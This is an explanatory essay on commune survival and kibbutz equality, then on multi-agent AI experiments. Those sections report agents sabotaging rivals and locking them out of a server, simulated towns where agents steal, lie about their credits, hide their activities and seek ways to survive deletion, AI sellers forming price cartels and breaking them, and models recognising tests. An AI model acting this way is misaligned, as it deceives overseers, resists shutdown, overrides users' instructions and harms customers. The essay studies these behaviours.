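The paper's conclusion that almost all earlier researchers were wrong about religion is stronger than these numbers justify. The best estimate still has religion raising the odds by half, and 233 communes were too few to distinguish that from no effect. The religious communes were also about three and a half years older on average. If religion had helped them reach that age, an analysis that holds age constant would hide part of its effect. The data also exclude monasteries and Hutterite colonies, which are among the strictest religious communities.

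As with states and firms, older communes may have been less likely to disband only because fragile ones had already broken up. The number that disbanded is also uncertain, because the researchers could not trace 96 of the 550 communes in their initial sample. The estimated half-life is about 17 years based on the traced communes, but would be about nine if all 96 others had disbanded.

### Leaving the kibbutz

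The founders of the Israeli kibbutzim, mostly secular socialists, set up communities that pooled all income and shared it equally. The first dates from 1910, and about a century later there were 268, with some 120,000 members. They have lasted far longer than most secular communes in America, although equal sharing gives the most productive members a reason to leave.

Suppose five members produce 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4, and each receives 8. Outside, each could earn what they produce. The most productive member leaves, which lowers everyone else's share to 7, so the next one leaves as well, much as the hardest workers left Axtell's teams. How far this goes depends on what a leaver has to give up, such as a house or the use of common property:

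| Value a leaver gives up | Members who leave | Share of each who stays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | those producing 12, 10, 8 and 6 | 4 |
| 2 | those producing 12 and 10 | 6 |
| 3 | the one producing 12 | 7 |
| 4 | nobody | 8 |

Total output is the same in every row because people who leave keep producing elsewhere, but the group loses its insurance. A young person who does not yet know whether they will produce 12 or 4 may want to join a group that guarantees 8, but the guarantee is worth little if everyone who turns out to produce 12 leaves.

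Ran Abramitzky's *Brain Drain and Adverse Selection* (2004) tested this by tracing individuals from Israel's 1983 census to its 1995 census. It found that people who moved from kibbutzim to cities had better earning prospects than those who stayed, and that people who joined a kibbutz had worse prospects than people who did not. The Bank of Israel published a review of his book *The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, and the review cautions against generalising from those twelve years to the kibbutzim's whole history.

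Members could not sell their share of the kibbutz when they left, which kept many of them from leaving. Stanford Magazine quotes Abramitzky as saying "you can't take your house or your share of the kibbutz swimming pool". He could test the effect because a debt crisis in the late 1980s hit some kibbutzim much harder than others. In *The Limits of Equality*, Abramitzky (2008) found that fewer members left the wealthier kibbutzim, which also kept incomes more equal. A shock that shrinks the common property has the same effect as moving up the table from 4 to 2.

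A kibbutz in that position can keep its members by sharing less. If each of the five keeps half of what they produce and pools the rest, the most productive gets 10 instead of 8, and common property worth 2 is then enough to keep everyone from leaving. By 2004 most kibbutzim had made a change of this kind, letting members keep part of their earnings and using the rest as a safety net. Only about 15% still shared all income equally. Kibbutzim in the more socialist of the two main federations were almost 20 percentage points more likely to have kept full equality, so ideology also seems to have slowed the change.

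Shirking appears to have been a smaller problem than members leaving. For many years kibbutz members had a higher standard of living than the average Israeli, which would be hard to explain if most of them had stopped working. They lived and ate together, so they could easily see who was avoiding work, and they could make life unpleasant for anyone who did.

### Whether strict rules create commitment

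A strict commune may last because its rules turn ordinary recruits into loyal members, or because only people who are already loyal will join. The theory of costly signalling needs only the second explanation, in which the rules keep free riders out. A more damaging possibility for the theory is that the rules have no effect on how long a commune lasts. A group founded by zealots might adopt harsh rules and last for decades, but might have lasted just as long without them.

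Nobody has assigned rules to communes at random, so the historical records cannot settle this. Members of secular communes also made sacrifices, but their communes lasted no longer for it, which is evidence against the idea that hardship alone breeds loyalty. Sorting and zealous founders both fit that result. Studies of later communes leave the same doubt. *The Success of American Communes* describes work by Hugh Gardner, who scored recently formed communes on how much time, money and self-denial they required. He found that the more successful ones required more. Yet Bader and colleagues note that, in Gardner's data, communes that shared property broke up sooner. Sharing property may demand sacrifice, but it also attracts people who own little.

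Kibbutzim relied partly on long trial periods to screen applicants. These trials did not screen members' own children, who accounted for most of the kibbutzim's growth after the founding decades. According to Stanford Magazine, the children were less ideologically zealous than their parents had been, so practical considerations mattered more to them. Screening applicants can therefore protect a group from free riders without making its members' children want to stay.

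Personal ties may do more to keep people in a commune. Bader and colleagues cite the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki, who asked commune members which other members they loved. The more often members named someone, the less likely that person was to leave, and nothing else he measured predicted departure as well.

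## AI agents with incompatible orders on one server, and AI towns

A language-model agent usually gets its objective from a person's written instructions and works until it judges the job finished. In most experiments it has no history with the other agents it meets, so it lacks the personal ties that kept people in communes.

### Three orders for one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment on AI agents with conflicting orders. Three copies of one model shared a server that ran a Python program. Each copy had orders to convert the program to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, and none knew at first that the others existed. Only one version could replace the original, so at most one copy could carry out its orders. The agents had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each of several of its Claude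 models.

With every model, the agents soon noticed that something was undoing their work and assumed that someone was doing it on purpose. They sabotaged one another's versions, protected their own and disguised what they were doing. The sabotage grew more aggressive over time.

Each run had one of four outcomes: one agent locked the others out of the server (settlement by force), all but one agent gave up (passivity), all three agreed on a way to stop (truce), or the conflict was never settled.

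| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | most by force or not at all, with dozens unsettled |
| Opus 4.8 | most settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | most settled within two hours, some by force and then a truce |
| Mythos 5 | 98% in a truce, sometimes after force |

The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look gentler than it was, because the truces apparently include runs in which one agent locked the others out, then let them back in and made peace. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action faster and do not necessarily coordinate better. One agent running on Mythos Preview reasoned that a lockout was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable.

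An agent that has locked its rivals out has already won. If it cared only about carrying out its own order, it would have no reason to let them back in, so the agents that made these late truces cannot have been too weak to keep fighting.

Agents stopped fighting when they discovered that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. These agents left apologies in the shared files, removed their sabotage, explained the clash and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote: "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly".

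The discovery removed the fear that makes Hobbes's farmer attack first, but the three agents still had incompatible orders for the same program. It may also have changed what each agent thought its user wanted. Anthropic gives the example of someone who asks an agent to buy new shoes and also cares about the size and price without saying so. Similarly, someone who asks for a Rust version presumably doesn't want a colleague's work destroyed to get it.

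Anthropic suspects that reaching a truce requires predicting how others will react and knowing when to stop and ask a person. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals. The experiment may have made a truce easier to reach, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. An agent that was ready for a truce probably faced two others that were also ready, which would be less likely if three different companies had built the agents.

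Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 also coordinated badly when their orders didn't conflict. In another Anthropic experiment, groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game together. In the largest groups, agents on these two models proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but got few of them into the game, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had fewer conflicts, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 shared files extensively and still completed most of their changes. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 may therefore have struggled on the server partly because they have general difficulty working alongside other agents.

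### Ownership by tournament

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to measure how well each version of the program performed and keep the winner. In the run Anthropic describes, the Rust agent expected Rust to do well in such a test. It looked for measures the others would accept as neutral, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents gave up their claims.

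The contest model explains why an agent might accept a test that it will probably lose. Suppose control of the program is worth 90 to each agent. If three equal rivals fight for it, each uses resources worth 20 and wins a third of the time, for an average gain of 10. A test that uses almost no resources is better than fighting for any agent with more than a one in nine chance of winning it. Even if the test strongly favours the Rust agent, giving it a 70% chance and the others 15% each, their expected gains are about 63, 13.5 and 13.5, so all three do better than by fighting.

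The losers' acceptance of the result is harder to explain. After the test, a loser gets nothing by conceding but could expect 10 from a new three-way fight, so on these numbers the agreement is not stable. The Go and TypeScript agents conceded anyway, presumably because they gave some weight to the agreement itself or to leaving the program in working order.

By conceding, the agents also dropped their users' instructions. Two users were going to be disappointed in any case, but the agents decided which two. Suppose the Go version would be worth 50 to its user, whose staff know only Go, and the Rust version would be worth 20 to the user who asked for it. If the agents choose Rust because of a performance test, they avoid a fight, but their users get 30 less value in total. When the agents called in a human instead, the users could still compare those values themselves. Agreement among agents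 can also harm people other than their users, as when AI sellers in another Anthropic experiment agreed to keep their prices up.

### Five towns that differed only in their model

Four hours is too short for laws or lasting loyalties to develop. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), published in May 2026, describes how the company Emergence AI left agents together for 15 days in five simulated towns. Each town had ten agents and the same roles, rules and starting resources. Four of the towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

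An agent's energy runs down constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. It can also receive credits as a gift, or steal up to ten at a time. Theft, assault and arson are crimes, but the agents have tools for committing them. New laws need the support of 70% of all agents. The town has a police station, but Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) point out in *Guardrails Between Agents* that reporting a crime there had no effect.

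| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Proposals and votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 58 proposals, 332 votes, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 26 proposals, 55–85% of votes in favour |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | most votes of any town, about 55% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about four days | a few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within seven days | 2 proposals, no votes |

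The crime figures come from Emergence AI's own summary, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. The proposal counts for the Gemini and GPT-5-mini towns come from the news site Gizmodo. Akkil and colleagues count only 237 crimes in the mixed town.

The amount of crime alone cannot explain why all ten Grok agents died while all ten Gemini agents stayed alive. Both towns averaged roughly 46 crimes a day, and crimes made up 4.6% of actions in the Grok town and 5.3% in the Gemini town. Agents could die only by running out of energy or by a vote to remove them, so a punch could not kill anyone directly. Theft could kill indirectly, by taking the credits a victim needed to recharge.

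All the agents in the GPT-5-mini town died because they failed to do what they needed to survive, not because they competed destructively. The town had almost no crime. The agents also had little to do with one another, declaring about one relationship out of a possible 90. Since credits came largely from other agents' votes and gifts, even an active agent might have struggled among nine passive ones.

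In the Claude town, the agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inaction, and eventually added 32 articles to the constitution. Emergence AI suggests that the 98% approval rate means the agents were rubber-stamping proposals. The voting rules may partly explain the high rate. A proposer counts as a supporter, so a proposal passes automatically once six others vote for it. The town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, so voting probably often ended before the last three agents had voted. Any objections they had would not appear in the figures.

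The Claude agents committed no crimes, but they lied to get credits. Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' messages against the record of who held what, and found 18 in which a Claude agent claimed to have no credits left, and often begged for one, while it still had some. They found seven such messages in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. The Grok town lasted only about four days, so its daily rate was close to the Claude town's. These counts exaggerate the number of separate lies, because a plea sent to five neighbours counts five times. Still, an agent that lives on its neighbours' gifts while hiding its own credits is free riding, which a law against theft would not prevent.

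### A Claude agent in mixed company

The mixed town had two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents. Emergence AI reports that Claude agents turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed town, though they had been peaceful in their own. It suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its neighbours.

The evidence for this is three crimes by Kade, a Claude agent. According to Akkil and colleagues, a Gemini agent called Flora burned down Kade's home twice and the public library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Kade committed no other crimes in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude agent committed none.

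That looks more like retaliation than copying the neighbours. An agent that attacks only when provoked would have a clean record in a town where nobody burns houses, so Kade may have had the same disposition in both towns. Retaliation can sustain cooperation in a repeated game, but it did not deter Flora, which set fire to 12 buildings two days later.

The Grok agents changed more, and they committed fewer crimes in the mixed town, where crimes made up 0.4% of their actions, compared with 4.6% in their own town. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the more law-abiding agents around them. A lack of willing opponents could also explain the drop. In the Grok town, the first agent to be punched immediately punched back, and within 90 minutes the agents had moved on to threats and theft. Agents that retaliate against every attack will feud with one another, but may stay peaceful among neighbours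 that seldom attack first.

Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 crimes, while the third Gemini agent committed three. The model an agent runs on therefore cannot fully explain how many crimes it commits. Its role doesn't explain this in any simple way either, since the third Gemini agent was the town's "conflict mediator", whose instructions told it to "manufacture productive conflict".

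The mixed town's crime count eventually stopped rising. Akkil and colleagues suggest the agents may have developed some restraint, but according to Emergence AI, the count levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, and those deaths would be enough to explain it.

Like Muir's hens, the agents could not move elsewhere, so the towns do not test whether a member would gain by leaving. The closest thing to leaving was removal by vote. Emergence AI describes an agent named Mira that cast the deciding vote for its own removal after its relationships and the town's government had broken down.

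The towns also provide little evidence about persistence. None gained a new member, so it is unknown whether newcomers would have kept the founders' laws. The mixed town approved a proposal to create an agent called Lux, and the survivors prepared a welcome procedure and published a letter to it, but Lux never appeared.

Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a group of language-model agents that leave lessons and handover notes for later versions of themselves. Writing more notes does not stop the agents from losing information when they compress what they remember.

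### Single runs and later experiments

The figures for each town come from one run. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say that the broad outcome was the same every time, although the numbers varied. They do not claim that the models caused the differences between towns. They chose fast, inexpensive models, and the Grok town used a version that does not reason before it acts.

Every agent was told that it needed influence. The instructions listed punching as one way to gain it, but also classed violence as a crime. They may have increased crime in towns where agents were willing to commit it, but they cannot explain why the towns differed, since all the towns had the same instructions.

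Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town to test their own system for blocking crimes, and ran it 79 times with only Grok agents. Runs with identical rules turned out very differently, so a single run is a weak guide to how a Grok town behaves. In one of their studies, one agent whose prompt had encouraged it to offend committed between 86% and 100% of the crimes. It also received 54 of the 57 punishments, with no visible effect. The median time between a punishment and the punished agent's next crime in that study was one simulated hour.

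Emergence AI has also run a second season, which was under way in early July, according to Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026). The company had announced newer models for it on the project's code page, *Emergence World*, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 and a reasoning version of Grok. This time seven towns ran for 16 days, and the company staged shocks such as phishing attacks and false information. 华尔街见闻's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, describes some of the results. In one scenario, agents believed false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. Agents also tried to hide their activities, and when they thought humans might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion. Because the company changed both the models and the conditions, these results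 cannot show whether newer models would have kept better order in the original towns.

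## AI sellers that agree prices and break the agreements

In Vending-Bench Arena, a test run by the AI safety company Andon Labs, agents each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. They take one another's customers by cutting prices, but they can also agree not to cut them. In the simulated towns, an agent could take a neighbour's credits only by stealing them.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player test behind the Arena. An agent starts with $500, looks for suppliers online, negotiates with them by email and stocks its vending machine. It pays $2 a day for its spot and goes out of business if it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. It is scored only on its bank balance at the end of the year. In the Arena, agents can also email one another, trade goods and send money, but Andon Labs still scores each agent separately.

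### A floor of $2.15

In July 2026, Andon Labs had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 compete with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Сизов (2026) explains in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* that the agents knew their rivals were AI models but saw only human names for them. They could write to a management address for help. Every message got the reply that someone might or might not act on the report, and nobody ever did.

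All three AI sellers were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days (Reece, 2026). The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but chose not to report it, reasoning that this was competition rather than fraud. When Opus matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus.

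Opus broke more agreements than Sol, though Sol's betrayal got the most attention. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. These numbers do not show how reliable each model was, because a model that makes more agreements has more to break. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games.

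Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Some reports, including Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), name Opus as the winner with $11,182. Andon Labs lists that figure as Opus's average balance in the single-player test.

### What a one-cent cut is worth

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) notes that customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so a one-cent price cut can take nearly every sale. Suppose three sellers buy drinks at $1.50 each and share 30 sales a day at $2.15. Each sells 10 and makes a profit of $6.50. If one seller cuts its price to $2.14 and takes all 30 sales, it makes $19.20 that day and the other two make nothing.

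If the others respond by selling at cost for ever, the cheat earns nothing after the first day. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

6.50/(1 − δ) ≥ 19.20, that is, when δ ≥ 0.66.

If n equal sellers share a daily profit of Π, each gets Π/n a day, and a seller who slightly undercuts the rest gets almost all of Π for one day. The cartel holds if Π/n ÷ (1 − δ) is at least Π, which means δ must be at least 1 − 1/n. This threshold is 1/2 for two sellers, 2/3 for three and 7/8 for eight. Two of the three sellers could also cheat together, but they would get only $9.60 each, so a pair has less reason to break away than a single seller does.

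Impatience cannot explain why Sol cheated. Only the final balance counts, so money earned late in the year is worth about as much as money earned early, and $19.20 is less than three days of cartel profit.

The known last day is a better explanation, but an incomplete one. As in the pot game, a known end should make cooperation unravel from the last day back to the first. But a seller who expected the others to keep to the agreed price until the end would do best to cut its own price only on the last day, whereas Sol cut its price at once.

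Sol may have expected a weak response. Opus matched Sol's price without starting a price war. If both rivals only match the price, all three share the sales at $2.14 and earn $6.40 each. Sol's cut would then earn it an extra $12.70 on the first day and cost it 10 cents on each later day, so the losses would take 127 days to cancel the gain. In practice, one of the three would probably cut to $2.13 long before then.

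Sol may also have aimed more at winning than at increasing its balance. Сизов describes the task as making more money than the other models. A cartel adds the same amount to every balance, so it does not help anyone win. If Sol cheats and a price war follows, no one earns anything from then on, but Sol stays $19.20 ahead. A seller that aims only to finish first therefore gains by cheating, however long the game lasts.

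### Cartels that hold

Some agents have made heavier threats. In one Arena run, Claude Opus 4.8 agreed to a cartel, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It often threatened a price war against sellers who went below the agreed prices. It told one such seller that it and an ally had "far deeper reserves" and that the seller would run out of money first.

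The daily fee gives such a threat force. When everyone sells at cost, each seller loses $2 a day, so one with $100 can last 50 days and one with $1,000 can last 500. This difference in reserves can help enforce a cartel, but it can also give the richest member a reason to destroy it. If that seller bankrupts both rivals in a 60-day price war, it gives up $390 in cartel profit but then makes all 30 daily sales at $2.15. It earns $13 a day more than its cartel share and recovers the $390 in 30 days.

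Anthropic found that agents colluded without needing threats in a pricing game with three to eight agents. All of them paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on price floors by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents could still see prices on a public listings board, and they matched one another's prices to the penny.

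Matching prices can result from collusion or from fierce competition, which makes sellers with the same costs all cut their prices to cost. How far prices are above cost distinguishes the two cases. Anthropic calls the result collusion but does not report that gap or how many rounds the price floors lasted.

A public board helps customers find the cheapest seller, but it can still make a cartel much easier to sustain by helping sellers catch anyone who undercuts them. If rivals see a cut to $2.14 and match it before any customer buys, the seller who made the cut earns $6.40 instead of $6.50. If they take a week to notice, that seller earns $19.20 a day for seven days, and even the threat of a permanent price war deters the cut only if the seller's daily discount factor is at least 0.94.

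Anthropic attributes the collusion to the agents' similarity. When every seller reasons in the same way, none is likely to propose a price floor just to undercut it, as Sol did to two models from other companies. But similar agents can also fail together. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to one another all chose the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their scores.

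A cartel also needs every seller to join. In five Arena games between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. If two sellers hold their price at $2.15, a third outside the agreement can charge $2.14 and take all their customers. Fable 5 finished behind both rivals, though it had also done worse than the best models when it ran a machine alone.

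### Pricing programs without messages

Economists were studying collusion between programs before language-model agents existed. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues gave each of two simulated firms a simple learning program. Each program tried out prices, kept a running estimate of each price's long-run profit given the previous round's prices, and gradually came to favour the prices with the highest estimates. The programs could not communicate, and nothing in them referred to collusion.

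The programs learned to charge more than competing firms would. In most versions, their profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price too, and over the next several rounds both returned to about their earlier prices. The programs had learned to punish a price cut briefly and then raise prices again, which works like the mild punishment in the pot game. However, this took them hundreds of thousands of rounds, and two real firms would lose a lot of money in that time.

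Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a similar market. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although their instructions did not mention collusion. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices, which were lower when the agents were told that undercutting a rival usually brings more sales. The agents' written plans included avoiding a price war.

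### Five Claude models in 2026

Claude models have behaved very differently from one release to the next. Futurism and Claude World describe the cartel that Opus 4.6 organised, and the other results come from Andon Labs.

| Model | Month of report | Price-fixing with rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February | recruited all three rivals, at $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water |
| Opus 4.8 | May | less often than earlier models |
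| Fable 5 | June | the only model to propose it in five Arena games |
| Opus 5 | July | proposed or joined it in all six games |
| Opus 5.5 | September | none, after rejecting it about thirty times |

Andon Labs also compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but a larger share of its emails were also about coordination.

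The models often described price-fixing as wrong. Fable 5 called it "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". Opus 5 noted that it could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, then proposed setting price floors and dividing products among the sellers. When Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel, it seemed to do so to avoid a penalty, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons.

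Andon Labs suspects that models misbehave when their training has rewarded it. According to a post on X collected by Backlist, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 says the model did worse than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench partly because it was poor at resisting adversarial agents. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. Training a model to be less ruthless might also make it easier for others to cheat, but the two need not go together, since GPT-6 Astra never lied in the single-player test and still earned the most, with an average of $15,515.

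Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports "no new concerning alignment properties". According to TechFeed, Anthropic also said the model had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Opus 5 nevertheless joined a cartel in every Arena game. These statements can both be true, because Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 had done similar things and a model may behave differently when it has rivals to beat.

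Models may also behave differently because they recognise the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered reading the paper about the single-player version, and suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap and a customer's complaint was a test question. A model may collude more freely than it would in a real shop if it thinks its customers are imaginary, or less freely if it thinks examiners are watching. Opus 5.5's thirty refusals are encouraging, but they would be stronger evidence about real markets if the model could not tell that it was in a test.

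The September games were also more profitable than the July ones. GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 did not collude, and finished with averages of $10,530, $8,094 and $7,930. Their total was about $26,600, compared with about $17,600 for the three sellers in July. This shows that AI sellers can do well without a cartel, but not that cartels lose money, because the newer models may simply be better at running a shop.

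### Penalties and prohibitions

A real cartel cannot ask a court to enforce its agreement, because the agreement is illegal. Sol's complaint to management was a request for that kind of enforcement. A competition authority instead tries to punish sellers for keeping the agreement.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to prevent collusion in markets where AI agents choose how much to produce. Each of three conditions was run 90 times. Without rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs. A written prohibition in the agents' instructions made no reliable difference. When a separate system looked for evidence of coordination and imposed penalties announced in advance, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. These results fit the Arena, where Fable 5 itself stated the prohibition and then ignored it, and where the risk of a penalty sometimes stopped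 Opus 4.8 from colluding.

Fines can reduce the gain from collusion without ending it. Suppose each of the three sellers can expect to pay $3.25 a day in fines while the cartel lasts, and a seller who leaves pays nothing. Membership is then worth $3.25 a day instead of $6.50, and the required discount factor rises from 0.66 to 0.83, so sufficiently patient sellers would still collude. Expected fines have to exceed $6.50 a day to make membership unprofitable, so an authority that catches one cartel in ten has to set the fine at more than ten times the extra profit from colluding.

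Catching AI sellers that coordinate prices may be the harder part. Sellers who agree on a price floor by email leave a record, but they can also match one another's prices just by watching a public board, which leaves no record of an agreement. Under American law, parallel pricing without an agreement is generally legal.

### Who gains when the cartel breaks

The farmers' stable group protects the water they all need, but a stable cartel benefits its three members at the expense of everyone who buys from them. If a price war brings the price down from $2.15 to $1.50, the 30 customers save $19.50 a day, and the sellers lose the same amount. If ten more people, who value a drink at $1.83 on average, each buy one at the lower price, they gain about $3.30 in total. The cartel therefore wastes only about $3.30 a day, and most of its harm is money moving from customers to sellers.

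Cheating helps customers only if the price keeps falling. Sol's cut to $2.14 saved 30 customers a total of 30 cents, while Sol gained $12.70, mostly at its rivals' expense.

New sellers would also threaten the cartel. A fourth machine could make a profit at $2.15. If its owner joined the agreement, each seller's share would fall to about $4.90 a day and the required discount factor would rise to 3/4. If the owner stayed out, the new machine could undercut the other three. Firms and communes need recruits to outlast their founders, but each new member of a cartel reduces the others' shares. The Arena keeps the same sellers all year, so it does not test whether a new AI seller would keep its predecessor's promises.

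Customers can also lose money without a cartel. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across its six Arena games, and Opus 5.5, which never fixed a price, also refused to refund customers.

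## AI agents sharing a limited resource

A fishery or a pasture may never recover from a year of overuse, whereas sellers whose cartel collapses can form another one the next day, because a price war leaves their customers in place. The biologist Garrett Hardin described the danger of overuse in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), using the example of herders on a pasture open to all. Suppose each extra cow earns its owner 1 but costs the ten herders who share the pasture 2 in lost grazing. The owner bears a tenth of that cost, or 0.2, and gains 0.8 overall, so every herder keeps adding cows. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". He thought the remedy was private ownership, or rules backed by coercion.

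In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which users of a shared resource had avoided ruining it by governing themselves. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. The village still enforced it in the twentieth century. Farmers around Valencia have shared irrigation water for centuries and settle their disputes in a weekly court. In lasting cases like these, it was clear who could use the resource, the users could change the rules, monitors answered to the users, and penalties started small. Ostrom chose many of her cases because they had lasted, so they are not evidence of how often self-government works. She also described fisheries where it had failed.

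Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested some of these ideas in a laboratory for *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992). Eight people divided tokens between a safe investment, which paid 5 a token, and a shared resource, which paid 23 − 0.25X a token, where X was the total number of tokens the group put into it. The group's gain over the safe investment is X(18 − 0.25X), which peaks at 324 when X is 36. But each player ignores the losses their tokens impose on the others, so in equilibrium each puts in 8, X is 64, and the gain is 128, about 40% of the maximum. The table shows what groups achieved when each player had 25 tokens.

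| Condition | Share of the maximum gain | After subtracting fines and their cost |
|---|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | 21% | – |
| Players can pay to fine one another | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion | 55% | – |
| Repeated discussions | 73% | – |
| One discussion, with fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| Discussion, and the group votes to have fines | 93% | 90% |

When groups did not talk, fines cost more than they added, leaving the groups worse off than with no fines. Groups that talked and then chose to adopt fines rarely had to use them. Those groups may have been more cooperative from the start, since other groups given the same choice voted against fines.

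### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the version of this problem that most later work on language models has adapted. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses permanently. A group survives if the lake lasts twelve months.

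A full lake can supply 50 tons a month, or 10 for each of five agents. If four agents keep to 10, the fifth could take the remaining 60 tons at once and end the fishery. Taking 10 tons every month is worth 10/(1 − δ) to that agent, where δ is the value it places on a ton next month relative to a ton now. This is at least as good as emptying the lake when δ is 5/6 or more, so a patient agent has no reason to empty the lake unless it expects the others to overfish.

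Piatti and colleagues tested groups of AI agents in three scenarios, including a shared pasture and a polluted river. Across all three, groups running on GPT-4o, the best model, survived in 53% of runs, while groups running on most of the other models never did. Several models used up the resource in the first month, which gave each agent 20 units instead of the 120 it could have had over the year.

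Many of these groups failed because they misjudged the consequences of their harvests, whereas Hardin's herder understands the consequences and adds the cow anyway. When the researchers asked single agents how much to harvest, no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time, and the models that did better on such questions also kept the resource going longer. Telling the agents how much everyone could take before the stock shrank extended survival by four months on average. Talking also helped the agents, as it had helped people. Agents that could not talk to each other overused the resource by 22% more.

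GovSim also includes a small test of whether cooperation lasts when a newcomer joins. After four GPT-4o agents had fished together for three months, an agent joined that cared only about its own profit and had not seen the earlier discussions. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs, the newcomer took a large catch, then cut back after the others objected.

Groups of newer models can do much better but still be vulnerable to one bad member. In *Social Priors* (2026), groups running on a reference model reached the twelfth month in all five runs. The researchers then replaced one of the five agents with one whose model had undergone what they call antisocial training. None of the 15 mixed groups reached the twelfth month, and on average they lasted less than four months. GovSim's agents can complain about an overfisher, but they cannot fine it or shut it out, so the other four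 could only fish less or overfish too.

### Thirty requests a second

Agents that cannot communicate may use up a shared resource even when none of them is antisocial. Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system that could handle only a limited amount of work. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

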